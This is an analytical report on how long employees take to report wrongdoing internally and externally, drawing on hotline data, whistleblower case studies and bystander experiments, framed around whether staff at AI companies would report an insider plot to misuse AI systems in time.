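# How Long Insiders Wait Before Reporting Wrongdoing Outside Their Organization

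## What the delay is and how it can be measured

People who see wrongdoing at work seldom go straight to the police or a newspaper. They hesitate, speak to a manager or compliance office, wait for an answer, and only sometimes take the matter outside. This can take anywhere from days to years. Researchers have written about whistleblowing since the 1970s, but they have focused mostly on who speaks up and why, and much less on how long it takes.

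The length of the delay matters for companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI). If a few people at such a company were secretly using its systems to seize power and needed only weeks to finish, the usual delay helps predict whether a colleague who noticed would tell anyone outside in time.

Nobody knows whether such a plot would take weeks, but it might, because AI could do work for which plotters once needed many skilled and willing people. The forum post *Mythos and AI-enabled coups* argues that a small group with a model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Claude Mythos could attack important digital infrastructure faster and with less expertise. Outsiders might also see little of the plot. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes developers running highly capable models in-house with limited external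 oversight, and mentions misuse by insiders among the dangers. In that case, the plotters' colleagues would be the most likely to notice first.

### Whistleblowers, reports and leaks

*Organizational Dissidence* (Near and Miceli, 1985) defined whistleblowing as current or former members of an organization disclosing illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices there to someone who may be able to act, and most researchers still use this definition. Some earlier writers had reserved the word for people who went public. Near and Miceli also included complaints made inside the organization, because telling anyone shows that somebody knows about the wrongdoing and means to stop it. They included people whose job is to report, such as internal auditors, but left out anyone with the authority to end the practice alone. At an AI company, a security engineer who reviews access logs could be a whistleblower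 about improper access, but a chief executive who could revoke that access alone could not.

An internal report is a concern that someone raises with anyone inside the organization, such as a manager, the compliance office, a hotline or the board. A hotline counts as internal even if an outside contractor answers the phone, because the report goes to the employer. An external report goes to a regulator, legislator, court, police force, campaign group or journalist.

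A leak is an unauthorized release of confidential material, usually to the press and in secret. It is also an external report if the material discloses wrongdoing, so a leaked product plan does not count. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) includes several leakers, among them Chelsea Manning, who passed US military files to WikiLeaks, and Reality Winner, who sent an intelligence document to the news site The Intercept. Both leaked anonymously but were later identified.

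### Four stretches of the delay

Near and Miceli treated whistleblowing as a series of decisions. An observer judges whether the activity is wrong, then decides whether to report it. The organization decides whether to stop the activity and whether to punish the observer for speaking up. This cycle can run once inside the organization and again outside it. *Applying a Lens of Temporality to Better Understand Voice About Unethical Behaviour* (Brooks, Richmond and Blenkinsopp, 2023) marks three points on a similar timeline: when people become aware of a problem, when they speak up, and when someone acts on what they said.

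Three points are too few when the wrongdoers run the company and only an outsider could stop them, because the time a concern stays inside the company must then be measured separately. An invented case shows how to divide the delay more finely. On 5 January an executive at an AI company starts diverting computing capacity to a private project, and on 20 February the executive falsifies a usage record to hide it. On 2 March an engineer notices that the record does not match the machines' actual use. She keeps checking, and by 30 March she is convinced of wrongdoing. On 9 April she tells the compliance office, which does nothing. On 18 June she writes to a regulator, and on 6 August the regulator orders a halt.

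Her delay has four stretches:

- Recognition time, from the first sign of wrongdoing to being convinced of it: 28 days.
- Time to a first internal report, counted from conviction: 10 days.
- The internal stage, from the first internal report to the first external one: 70 days.
- Recipient lag, from the external report to action or publication by whoever received it: 49 days.

The total is 157 days. Someone who skips the company altogether has no internal stage, and goes from conviction directly to an external report.

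The wait before the first report can be short even when the wait after it is long. At the Bristol Royal Infirmary, an English hospital where more than 30 children died after heart surgery, staff were raising concerns by 1986. Brooks and colleagues recount that staff raised more than 100 formal concerns over the next nine years, and that managers took them seriously only in 1995. Nearly all of the delay came after the first report, so speaking up sooner would have saved little time.

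Several well-known sources appear to measure "time to report", but each covers a different part of the engineer's timeline. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), uses investigators' accounts of their own cases to measure the time from the start of a fraud to its detection. *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026), from NAVEX, a company that sells reporting systems to employers, measures the time from the alleged incident to the internal report. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative, a US association, has published survey figures on how soon people reported misconduct after observing it, which are repeated in a short brief from the EBCI Office of Internal Audit and Ethics, *Reporting of Observed Misconduct* (2022). Beri and Baker measure the time from discovery to the first tip, whether internal or external. *Whistleblowing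 as a protracted process* (Vandekerckhove and Phillips, 2017) uses coded notes from a British advice line for whistleblowers to count successive attempts to raise a concern, and gives no figure in days.

| Source | What it counts | Result for the invented engineer |
|---|---|---|
| ACFE | Start of the fraud to detection | 94 days, taking her internal tip as the detection |
| NAVEX | Alleged incident to internal report | 48 days, taking the false record as the incident |
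| Survey figures in the brief from EBCI Office of Internal Audit and Ethics | Observation to report | 38 days |
| Beri and Baker | Discovery to first tip | 10 days, if discovery means conviction |
| Vandekerckhove and Phillips | Attempts to raise the concern | 2 attempts |

The same person's delay can therefore be measured as 10, 38, 48 or 94 days, and none of these figures includes the ten weeks she then spent waiting for the compliance office.

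### Silent witnesses, uncertain dates and famous cases

Most data on delay leave out silent witnesses, the people who saw wrongdoing and never reported it. NAVEX's data for 2025 consist of 2.37 million reports, so they include only people who reported. ACFE's study covers 2,402 frauds, all of which had been discovered. Vandekerckhove and Phillips started with 1,000 callers and set aside 132 who had so far only said that they intended to raise a concern. That was sensible for a study of what happens after people speak up, but it removed the callers who were still delaying.

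The survey figures need care for the same reason. According to the EBCI Office of Internal Audit and Ethics, 70% of those who observed misconduct reported it within a week, and another 15% waited up to a month. These percentages probably cover only people who reported, since otherwise just 15% of observers would have either taken longer or never reported. If so, they don't show how many observers never reported.

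Other study designs can include witnesses who never reported. Miceli and Near (1985), in *Characteristics of Organizational Climate and Perceived Wrongdoing Associated with Whistle-Blowing Decisions*, used questionnaires from a random sample of nearly 8,600 employees in 15 organizations to compare observers who reported with observers who did not. The comparison shows who reports, but not how quickly. Experimenters can ask about timing directly. When Scheetz and Wall (2019), in *Making Crime Pay*, studied when people would report a fraud externally, 16 participants answered that they never would, apparently because they feared job loss or other retaliation. These answers are only stated intentions, and participants risk nothing by saying they would report soon.

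The dates are also a problem, because a hotline can record when an incident allegedly happened even if the witness learned of it much later. NAVEX's benchmark report counts from the date of the alleged incident, while a NAVEX press release on Mondaq counts from when the matter "occurred or was witnessed", which for the engineer are two different days. She could fairly enter 5 January, 20 February or 2 March on the form, giving a delay of 94, 48 or 38 days. The recorded delay can be too long if the incident stayed hidden for a year before the witness discovered it, or too short if someone who has watched a practice for a year reports only last Tuesday's instance. The second error could be common, since 86% of the advice-line cases concerned wrongdoing that recurred. Vandekerckhove and Phillips warn that the duration of the wrongdoing does not show how long the caller had been raising it.

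ACFE's measure starts earliest, on the first day of the fraud. The median fraud in its study lasted 12 months before detection, and the fraudster had tried to conceal it in 89% of cases, so much of that year may have passed before anyone had something to report. Frauds by owners and executives lasted a median of 23 months, compared with 8 months for ordinary employees. The gap could reflect better concealment or more frightened witnesses, but the measure cannot separate the two because it includes the time before anyone noticed the fraud.

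Recognition time is the least certain of the four stretches, because even a study that asked witnesses when they noticed a problem would get an unreliable date. Brooks and colleagues point out that researchers could hardly be present when a problem first comes to light, unless they happened to be in the organization studying something else. They have to rely on memory, and people reinterpret what they remember. After the revelations about the film producer Harvey Weinstein, some people in Hollywood acknowledged a problem they had already been partly aware of, while others came to see familiar conduct differently. A witness who looks back may date recognition too early, because the signs now seem obvious, or too late, because an early date would be embarrassing.

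Famous cases have more precise dates, drawn from interviews, court papers and press accounts, but they are on record only because the disclosure happened. Beri and Baker drew their 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers, and they acknowledge that their sample contains only successful, well-known disclosures. At least 67% of these whistleblowers gave their first tip within a year of discovering the wrongdoing, but this doesn't show that two-thirds of all witnesses do. The whistleblowers on these lists also seem to be unusual. Half of the 30 took their first tip outside the organization, whereas 97% of whistleblowing began internally in the Australian public-sector surveys that Vandekerckhove and Phillips cite.

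It is harder to tell whether relying on famous cases makes the delay look longer or shorter. A report that stops a fraud in its second week seldom makes anyone famous, so the lists probably omit many of the fastest cases, along with all those that nobody reported. Advice-line records are skewed in a similar way because, as Vandekerckhove and Phillips note, people whose manager promptly fixed the problem had no reason to call.

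### Skewed delays and the window test

Delays are lopsided because they can't be shorter than zero days but have no upper limit, so a few very long waits can greatly raise the average. Suppose ten witnesses to ten different plots each told an outsider, after total delays of 4, 6, 9, 12, 15, 19, 28, 60, 150 and 700 days. The mean (the sum divided by ten) is about 100 days, which is longer than eight of the ten people took. Without the last witness, it would be 34. The median is the middle of the ordered list, here 17 days, halfway between 15 and 19. It would still be 17 if the longest delay were 7,000 days instead of 700. Percentiles describe other points on the list in the same way. The 90th percentile is 150 days because nine of the ten witnesses took that long or less.

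NAVEX's typical gap between incident and report is 8 days when calculated from medians and 24 when calculated from means, a difference the company attributes to outliers. In Beri and Baker's sample, ongoing wrongdoing lasted a median of 3 years and a mean of about 7, with two cases of 26 and 38 years raising the mean.

For AI companies, the question is whether witnesses report outside within the window, the period in which a report could still stop the wrongdoing. Neither average measures this. The relevant figure is the share of all witnesses whose total delay, across all four stretches, is shorter than the window, with those who never report outside counted as failures. With a window of 30 days, seven of the ten witnesses above pass. If ten witnesses who never report outside are added, the share drops from 70% to 35%, and the median delay falls somewhere between 700 days and never. The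 mean becomes undefined, because witnesses who never report have no finite delay to include in the sum.

The share is the product of two others:

share in time = (share who ever report outside) × (share of those reports that come in time)

In the example, that is 50% times 70%, or 35%. Hotline records and famous cases can at best help estimate the second factor, and anyone who reads a short median delay as good news implicitly assumes that the first factor is 100%.

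One fast witness may be enough, so the chance of a timely warning can be higher than the chance that any particular witness reports in time. If five colleagues noticed the same plot and each independently had a 35% chance of reporting it in time, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.65⁵, or about 88%. But colleagues rarely act independently. They hear the same reassurances, fear the same boss and may each expect another to speak. People who wanted to keep a plot secret would also try to ensure that at most one colleague noticed it.

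The window also starts to close before anyone notices the wrongdoing. In the invented case, the executive had been working on the private project for 56 days when the engineer noticed the false record. If the project had needed 90 days to succeed, she would have had 34 days left. On the 34th day after noticing the record, she was convinced but had not yet told anyone.

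## Explanations of hesitation and the experiments that test them

The engineer in the invented case took 28 days to become convinced of wrongdoing and another 10 to tell the compliance office. Researchers have offered five main explanations for waits like hers. Colleagues who stay calm can make a worrying sign look harmless, and loyalty can make reporting feel like betrayal. Some people fear punishment or doubt that a report would change anything. Others expect to speak up but lose their courage when the time comes. Where the law pays for information, people may even expect to profit by waiting. Experimenters have tested all five explanations, mostly on students and online workers, and mostly over periods of minutes.

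### Ambiguity and other people's silence

In 1964 newspapers reported, in a largely false story, that as many as 38 people had overheard the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York and that none had stepped in. The story prompted the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley to ask whether extra witnesses could make help less likely. For *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), they had people fill in a questionnaire in a small room, either alone or in threes, and let smoke in through a vent in the wall.

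According to a psychology textbook chapter from CNM, a community college in New Mexico, people working alone noticed the smoke after about 5 seconds, and 75% reported it within four minutes. In the groups of three, more than 20 seconds passed on average before anyone noticed, and only 12% of groups reported the smoke within four minutes. Five of the eight groups never reported it, even when it filled the room.

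People who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time. If each member of a group of three had behaved as they would have alone, at least one would have reported it 98% of the time (1 − 0.25³), but someone did so in only 38% of the groups, about half the rate for a single person.

Psychologists call the mechanism pluralistic ignorance. Each person is unsure but stays outwardly calm, and takes the others' calm as a sign that they know something. When Latané and Darley put participants with two actors who ignored the smoke, only 10% reported it, according to the essay *Bystander Apathy*.

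A mismatch in a usage record is much easier to explain away than smoke. If the engineer mentions it at lunch and her colleagues shrug, she has some reason to worry less, since one of them might know of an innocent explanation. But if they shrugged only because she sounded unconcerned, their reaction is no reason to worry less.

In a second experiment, described in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968), each participant sat alone and talked over an intercom with what seemed to be one, two or five other people, one of whom then appeared to have an epileptic seizure. Of the participants who believed that nobody else could hear it, 85% had gone for help by the time the seizure ended, and the average response time was 52 seconds. With one other supposed listener the figures were 62% and 93 seconds, and with four they were 31% and 166 seconds. Participants could not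 see one another, so other people's calm faces could not have misled them. Darley and Latané attributed the delay to diffusion of responsibility, meaning that each listener felt less obliged to act because others could.

Those percentages are each listener's chance of helping. If five real people had been listening, each with an independent 31% chance of helping, at least one would have helped 84% of the time, almost the same as for a lone listener. For two listeners at 62% each, the figure is 86%. The larger number of listeners made up for each one's lower chance of helping. But in the smoke room, where people could watch each other, extra witnesses made it less likely that anyone would raise the alarm. Five engineers who discover a false record separately may therefore be a better safeguard than five who see it together in a meeting where nobody reacts.

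In *The Bystander-Effect*, Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011) later pooled about 105 studies with more than 7,500 participants. They confirmed that people help less when others are present, but the difference was smaller when someone was obviously in danger. In some situations, such as when bystanders could lend physical assistance, people were more likely to help if others were present.

Peter Fischer led an experiment in which participants saw a man become violent towards a woman. When the man was small and skinny, The Psychologist reported, 50% of those watching alone went to help, compared with 6% of those watching with someone else. When he was a large brute, the figures were 44% and 40%. This is encouraging for serious wrongdoing in general, but less so for a covert seizure of power, because visible danger made the difference in Fischer's experiment. Such a plot could do enormous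 harm even if a witness saw only an odd entry in a log.

Some evidence also concerns reports to the authorities. In 1998, a computer programmer named Larry Froistad confessed to murder in a message to an online self-help group of about 200 people. Only three of them reported it, although one report can be enough. In a survey on street harassment, *Bystanders' Intention to Intervene in a Street Harassment Scenario*, people were less likely to say they would call the police or help the victim if other bystanders were present. Their willingness to confront the harasser or ask others for help did not clearly change.

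Giving one person the responsibility for responding seems to shorten the delay. When researchers posted a question in about 400 online chat groups, they got an answer after an average of 51 seconds if they asked everyone and 37 seconds if they asked one member by name.

### Loyalty to colleagues and to the organization

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that when an organization goes wrong, its members can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to change it, which he called voice. Loyalty makes people slower to leave and more inclined to speak up, but Hirschman saw that it could also trap people with influence. Officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War stayed in the US government because they thought they could do more good there, and they felt more needed as the policy got worse.

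Hirschman's argument, though not about whistleblowing, suggests that loyal employees will report internally early and externally late, if at all. They would wait only briefly before their first report, then spend a long time in the internal stage.

Waytz, Dungan and Young (2013), in *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff*, studied loyalty to the wrongdoer rather than to the organization. They asked 83 online workers how likely they would be to report seven offences, ranging from taking $1 from a tip jar to a fatal stabbing. Average willingness, on a scale from 1 to 7, fell from 5.32 when the offender was a stranger to 4.27 when the offender was a close family member. People who valued fairness over loyalty were more willing to report, but the correlation was only 0.28, so this preference accounted for about 8% of the variation in willingness between people.

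Waytz and colleagues tested whether these values cause people to report by having 142 people write short essays on why fairness matters more than loyalty, or the reverse. Average willingness to report was 4.98 after the fairness essays and 4.47 after the loyalty essays. In a repeat experiment with 151 people, the gap was smaller, at 4.67 against 4.30. The essays made the most difference when the offender was a friend or relative, and no reliable difference for strangers. For embezzling $1,000 from an employer, the offence closest to the subject of this report, the gap was clear in the first experiment but could have been chance in the second.

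In another version of the experiment, 157 people wrote about either fairness or loyalty among online workers, then saw careless work supposedly done by a previous participant. They were asked whether the researchers should block that person from future studies and whether the person had broken any rules. The fairness group scored 4.36 and the loyalty group 3.72. Participants thought their answers affected that person's income, but they lost nothing by reporting.

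Another 135 people recalled a time when they had either reported someone they knew or decided not to. Those who had reported rated fairness as the stronger motive (7.98 out of 10, against 4.72 for loyalty), while those who had kept quiet rated loyalty higher (7.55, against 4.51 for fairness). Some people who kept quiet out of fear may have cited loyalty because it is a more respectable reason.

Loyalty appears to have a modest effect, but no participant in these studies had to choose between reporting wrongdoing and keeping a career. In a newspaper article about their work, Waytz and colleagues wrote that a five-minute writing task would not cause government contractors to leak confidential information.

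Whom people are loyal to also matters. Van Houwelingen, Bobocel and Okimoto (2025) argue that whistleblowers often have to choose between loyalties, and that reminding employees of the wider groups they belong to may make reporting easier. Someone who joined an AI company because of its public mission might report an executive out of loyalty to that mission, while an employee whose closest friends work on the same team might find the same report much harder to make.

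### Fear of punishment and doubt that reporting will help

In a 2010 study, Mansbach and Bachner gave Israeli nurses two written scenarios, one in which a colleague's misconduct could harm patients and one in which a manager's could. The nurses considered both very serious. They then rated their willingness to raise the matter with the wrongdoer, an internal ethics committee, an outside professional body, and the press. Vandekerckhove and Phillips report that willingness fell with each step from the wrongdoer to the press.

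Fear and a sense of futility would both produce this pattern, but so would other motives. A nurse might avoid the press because she expects to lose her job, because she doubts a journalist could protect the patient, or because she feels loyal to the hospital. She might also assume that the ethics committee would already have solved the problem. The study therefore shows that people are reluctant to report outside their organization, but not why.

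The 16 people who told Scheetz and Wall that they would never report a fraud externally gave more direct evidence of fear. But fear can only deter people who foresee the danger, and many whistleblowers do not. Rothschild and Miethe interviewed more than 200 American whistleblowers for a study published in 1999 and found that they had almost never predicted the consequences of speaking up. Many had told a manager about a problem, expecting the manager to fix it. Managers' attempts to discredit or punish them often made them more determined. Retaliation may therefore lead some people to report externally sooner, even though the fear of it keeps others quiet. The interviews left out these silent witnesses, so they can't show how many there were.

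There is less evidence on futility. According to a digest in The Psychologist, Miceli, Near and two colleagues suggested in 2012 that employers put most of their effort into protecting whistleblowers after they report and could do more beforehand. They recommended teaching staff how much evidence is enough, discouraging co-workers from dismissing each other's concerns, and persuading employees that they have some leverage. The advice about co-workers fits the smoke experiment, since a dismissive colleague can make a witness doubt both the evidence and whether reporting it would help.

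### Overestimated courage

People may also wait because they are less brave than they expected to be. Piero Bocchiaro, Philip Zimbardo and Paul van Lange tested this in Amsterdam in an experiment published in 2012. A researcher asked students to write a message encouraging others to join a study of sensory deprivation. He made clear that the study could harm participants and that he intended to hide this from them. The students could comply, refuse, or report him to an ethics committee by ticking a box on a form and putting it in a mailbox.

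Of the 149 participants, 77% complied, 14% refused and 9% reported the researcher. The experimenters described the same situation to another 138 students and asked what they would do. Only about 4% expected to comply, and 64.5% expected to report the researcher, according to a summary on Storyboard That, a site that hosts teaching materials. The share who said they would report him was therefore about seven times the share who did. The students were more realistic about their peers, but still expected 37% of their peers to report him.

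Reporting was easy because the form was available, the committee was independent of the researcher, and nobody risked losing a job. The experimenters found no significant personality differences among those who complied, those who refused and those who reported.

*On the dynamics of disobedience* (Bocchiaro and Zimbardo, 2017) describes a similar experiment with 600 students in Palermo, 100 in each of six conditions. The experiment had no reporting option, so it measured only refusal. 21% refused, while 86% of those who only read about the situation said they would, again a large gap.

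Cowardice may not fully explain the gap between what people say they would do and what students actually did. Bocchiaro and Zimbardo point out that asking people what they would do may itself hint that something is wrong. Students who met the researcher in person had no such hint, and some may have thought they were just helping a friendly scientist. If so, part of the gap arose because students did not recognize the wrongdoing, and in a workplace the same failure would lengthen recognition time.

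Two other conditions in Palermo are relevant to delay. When the researcher also asked for help at a series of long meetings, refusals rose to 59%, and one student admitted to refusing only because of the meetings. The inconvenience evidently put students off more than the danger to strangers did. In the other condition, a professor first asked students to give false testimony against a colleague. Of those who refused him, 42% also refused the researcher's request, twice the usual share. People may find it easier to object if they have recently objected to something else.

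### Rewards that can make waiting pay

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays for original information about securities fraud. Under the Dodd–Frank Act of 2010, a whistleblower can receive 10% to 30% of the money collected, but only if the sanctions exceed $1 million. For example, a fraud might lead to sanctions of $800,000 if reported today, but $1.2 million if reported in three months. A witness would get no award for reporting now, but might get $120,000 to $360,000 by waiting.

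Scheetz and Wall tested whether people think this way. They described a fraud to office workers and managers, varying whether it was above or below the $1 million threshold and whether participants knew about the Act. Those who knew about the Act seemed to intend to wait longer, although the SEC appears to assume that such knowledge speeds up reporting. Managers in particular appeared willing to wait while the fraud was below the threshold. In follow-up interviews, people were confused about whether the size of the fraud or the size of the sanctions determined the award, even with the rule in front of them. Accountants in a second experiment were more cautious and wanted to see first whether an internal report would work.

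Waiting can also reduce an award. The SEC said that two of its largest payments, $83 million shared by three people in 2018 and $30 million to one person in 2014, would have been larger if the whistleblowers had not delayed unreasonably. But the SEC can penalize a delay only if it finds out when the person first knew of the wrongdoing.

A case under an older law, the False Claims Act, shows how much delay can increase a whistleblower's reward. Scheetz and Wall describe a whistleblower who contacted lawyers in 1987, when the damage to the government was $13.1 million, and filed suit in 1990, when it was $41.5 million. The case settled for $59.5 million in 1994. The whistleblower received 22.5%, or about $13.4 million, which was more than the entire damage in 1987. The whistleblower may not have delayed to increase the reward, since such lawsuits take time to prepare.

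Rewards also encourage people to report. Feldman and Lobel (2010) offered participants a hypothetical reward of either $1,000 or $1 million and found that the larger sum made them more willing to report, especially when the offence was minor. In a 2013 experiment by Brink and colleagues, a reward for internal reports encouraged internal reporting when the evidence was weak. When the evidence was strong, it encouraged reports to the SEC, perhaps because participants misunderstood the rules. A reward can therefore lead more witnesses to report eventually while making some of them wait longer. That might be acceptable for fraud but not for a plot that could succeed within weeks, although a witness would have little reason to wait for such a plot to grow if its success would leave nobody to pay the award.

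### How much evidence a witness needs

Most of these explanations concern either how convincing a witness finds each new sign or how sure the witness wants to be before reporting. The following example uses illustrative numbers to show how small changes in either can add weeks to the wait.

Suppose the engineer starts with a 10% belief that the executive is doing something wrong, and will report once her belief reaches 60%. The arithmetic is easier in odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A 10% belief is odds of 1/9, and a 60% belief is odds of 1.5. By Bayes' rule, each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by how many times more likely that evidence would be if there were wrongdoing than if there were none. To go from 1/9 to 1.5, the evidence must multiply her odds by 13.5 in total.

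If she sees one new sign a week and each sign doubles the odds, her belief rises from 10% to 18%, 31%, 47% and then 64%, and she reports after the fourth sign. A single document that multiplies the odds by 20 would take her from 10% to 69% at once, which helps explain why some fast disclosures follow the discovery of a document.

The 60% threshold depends on what she thinks is at stake. Let B be the value to her of stopping real wrongdoing, C the harm of accusing an innocent person, and K the cost to her of reporting, whether or not she is right. If p is her belief that the wrongdoing is real, she should report when

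p × B > (1 − p) × C + K

which is the same as

p > (C + K) / (B + C)

With B = 10, C = 5 and K = 4, the threshold is 9/15, or 60%. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Change | Threshold | Weekly signs needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 4 |
| Reporting costs her nothing (K = 0) | 33% | 3 |
| Colleagues' calm makes each sign less convincing, so that it multiplies the odds by 1.5 instead of 2 | 60% | 7 |
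| She gives a report only an even chance of stopping the wrongdoing (B = 5) | 90% | 7 |
| She expects harsher punishment (K = 8.5) | 90% | 7 |
| She expects punishment that outweighs the good she could do (K above 10) | Over 100% | No number is enough |

The silent witness in the last row would not report the wrongdoing even if she were certain of it, so better evidence would make no difference. Her decision would change only if she had less to lose by reporting or could report to a more effective recipient.

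With a threshold of 90%, her odds would have to rise by a factor of 81, so she would need three more weekly signs in addition to the document.

The example makes the engineer's task too easy because it treats every sign as new information, when four weekly records with the same error might all come from one faulty meter. Plotters can also supply false explanations. If the executive tells her a plausible story that halves the odds she gives to wrongdoing, she loses a week's progress.

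### The cost of speaking first

The first person to report usually risks the most, because that person has the least support and is the easiest to dismiss as mistaken or disloyal. Dungan, Waytz and Young (2015) note that people who took part in questionable conduct often denigrate those who speak out against it. Once one colleague has reported, the next has more evidence and more support. Each witness therefore has a reason to wait for someone else to go first, and if they all wait, the wrongdoing goes unreported.

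A second example shows how this can cause delay even when everyone is certain of the wrongdoing. Suppose the first person to report loses 4 units, the others lose nothing by that report, and every witness loses 0.2 units for each day the wrongdoing continues. A witness who knows that nobody else has noticed gains nothing by waiting and reports immediately. A witness whose colleagues have also noticed loses 0.2 by waiting another day, but avoids losing 4 if one of them reports that day. Waiting and reporting are equally attractive when the chance that a colleague reports is 0.2/4, or 5% a day.

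If all the witnesses are equally inclined to wait, two of them will take about 10 days on average to produce a first report, and five will take about 16. Game theorists call this a war of attrition. If each day of wrongdoing did ten times as much harm, the averages would fall to 1 day and 1.6 days. Real employees don't calculate like this, and some would speak up immediately whatever their colleagues did, but the example shows how extra witnesses can delay a report that any one of them would have made alone.

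The Palermo experiment shows how much other people's objections can influence someone's decision to refuse. When two actors openly objected to the researcher's request, 76% of participants refused it, compared with 21% of those who faced him alone. Most seemed to decide immediately after the actors spoke. Some said afterwards that they would have written the message if the actors had not objected. Stanley Milgram found a similar effect in the 1960s, when he told participants to give another person what they believed were electric shocks. After watching others refuse, 90% also refused.

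Hearing about a refusal was much less effective. When the Palermo researcher only told participants that the previous student had declined, 26% refused, which was not reliably different from 21%. This is a problem for confidential hotlines because confidentiality makes reporting less risky but also hides each report from other witnesses, so several people may each believe they would be the first.

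### From minutes in a laboratory to months at work

These experiments are better evidence of what lengthens a delay than of how long it lasts. In the seizure experiment, believing that four other people were listening roughly tripled the average response time, from 52 to 166 seconds, but the same ratio may not hold for delays at work, such as the engineer's ten days. The sessions also ended after six minutes, so anyone who would have gone for help later counted as never helping. An employee has much longer to reconsider and can use the time to collect documents or consult a lawyer, but can also get used to the wrongdoing.

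The share of people who report is equally hard to apply to other settings. Only 9% of the Amsterdam students reported the researcher, although they risked little more than embarrassment. Employees risk their careers, which should make them more reluctant, but they may understand the harm better, and they have more than a few minutes to work up the courage. The share at an AI company could therefore be higher or lower than 9%.

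People are less likely to report wrongdoing or refuse to take part in it than they predict, but the size of the gap is uncertain. They overestimated their own whistleblowing about sevenfold in Amsterdam and their own refusal about fourfold in Palermo. These ratios can't simply be applied to every survey, because the gap depends partly on how clearly the question signals that something is wrong. Still, if most employees of an AI company said they would report a plot, it would be a mistake to expect most of them to do it.

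The same caution applies to the answers about timing that Scheetz and Wall collected. None of these experimenters told participants that the harm would become irreversible on a certain date. Fischer's experiment with a violent man suggests that people respond to obvious danger, but it can't show whether an engineer would speak sooner if she knew she had only 34 days.

The results should apply best when an employee also has only minutes to decide. If an executive asks an engineer during a meeting to grant improper access to a model, the engineer is in a similar position to the Palermo students, and two colleagues who object aloud could make a large difference. The experiments are much less informative about the ten weeks that the engineer in the invented case spent waiting for the compliance office to reply.

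## Hotline records: days between an incident and an internal report

Hotline records cover real employees who could lose their jobs, some of whom waited months before reporting. NAVEX has the largest collection, and its 2026 benchmark covers the 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organizations, with about 77 million employees, received in 2025. The typical gap between incident and report was 8 days, but that figure describes the typical organization rather than the typical person reporting, and few of the reports concern anything like a secret plot.

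Only a quarter of the reports came by phone, and a third came through web forms. The rest came in, for example, by email or through a conversation with a manager that someone then logged. Nearly half concerned workplace conduct, such as bullying, discrimination or pay. Another third fell under business integrity, which includes bribery and data protection, and only 2.3% concerned accounting. The catch-all category has included complaints that don't involve wrongdoing, such as too few snacks in the break room or feral cats in the company car park.

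NAVEX's figures on delay also include many reports from people who were mistaken, or at least could not convince their employer. At the median organization, investigators confirmed 44% of the allegations on which they reached a conclusion.

### How NAVEX calculates the gap

NAVEX finds the median gap within each organization, then takes the median of those medians. The result was 7 days in 2022 and 8 days in each of the three years since. The 24-day figure is instead the median of organizations' means.

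This method gives every organization the same weight, whatever its size. Suppose one company receives 1,000 reports with a median gap of 3 days, while two others receive 10 reports each, with medians of 8 and 40 days. The median of the three medians is 8 days, even though about half of all the reports came within 3 days.

Real organizations vary this much too. The median gap between an incident and an internal report was under 5 days at 31% of them, at least 30 days at about 17%, and at least 60 days at 8.5%.

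The benchmark does not show how much individual reporters vary, but its two averages allow a rough guess. If a company had a median gap of 8 days and a mean of 24, and its gaps followed a lognormal curve (a lopsided shape that often fits waiting times), about 46% of its reports would arrive within a week and 81% within 30 days. The slowest tenth would take more than 53 days. Real gaps may not follow this curve, but any company with this median and mean must have some reporters who take far longer than 8 days.

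Older NAVEX figures are much higher. According to JD Supra, a legal news site, the gap fell from 36 days in 2020 to 27 in 2021. NAVEX used only organizations' means at the time, so these figures should be compared with the mean-based figures for 2022 to 2025, which were 23, 25, 25 and 24 days. The delay therefore shortened until 2022 and has hardly changed since.

NAVEX's *When do people actually decide to make an internal report?* treats the 8 days as time since the employee witnessed the incident, and concludes that employees typically know about a problem for at least a week before reporting it. The data cannot show that, because the 8 days are counted from the incident itself, and an employee may have learned of it later.

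### Why accounting concerns take longer than safety concerns

The gap depends heavily on what people are reporting. NAVEX ranks organizations by their median gap for each type of concern, with these results in days for 2025:

| Type of concern | 10th percentile | 25th | Median | 75th | 90th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting, auditing and financial reporting | 1 | 5 | 15 | 47 | 151 |
| Misuse or theft of company assets | 1 | 4 | 9 | 29 | 67 |
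| Business integrity | 1 | 3 | 8 | 22 | 57 |
| Workplace conduct | 1 | 3 | 8 | 19 | 52 |
| Environment, health and safety | 1 | 2 | 5 | 12 | 37 |

These percentiles compare organizations by their median delay, not individual reporters. The 151 days in the first row means that at one organization in ten, the median accounting report came at least 151 days after the incident. The table therefore cannot show whether the engineer in the invented case, who reported 48 days after the false record, was slow compared with other people.

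The accounting row is partly an exception, because many organizations receive few accounting reports. There were roughly 54,000 in all, an average of about 13 per organization, and large employers probably received most of them. If an organization received only one, its median is that one reporter's delay. Some of the spread from 1 to 151 days therefore probably reflects differences between individual reporters rather than between organizations.

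The median accounting concern is reported 15 days after the incident, compared with 5 days for a safety concern. NAVEX suggests that accounting problems are more abstract and harder to confirm, while bullying or harassment affects people personally and makes them angry enough to report it quickly. A strange ledger entry is weaker evidence than a missing machine guard because it may have many innocent explanations. The longer delay for accounting concerns therefore fits the earlier calculation, in which weak evidence took weeks to add up to a firm belief.

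Concealment could produce the same difference even if nobody hesitated to report. People usually see a safety hazard when it occurs, but a false ledger entry may go unnoticed until someone closes the quarter's books or an auditor asks about it. The benchmark's delay figures include this time before discovery.

Fear may also delay reports. NAVEX notes that frightened employees may want to hire a lawyer or compile an irrefutable record first. But fear can also speed up a report, such as when someone who took part in a fraud hopes to get leniency by confessing first.

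Differences between employers may also explain part of the gap in delay between accounting and safety reports. Accounting concerns make up an unusually large share of reports at organizations that receive very few reports for their size. People at these organizations may be slower to report any kind of concern, which would lengthen the delays recorded for accounting.

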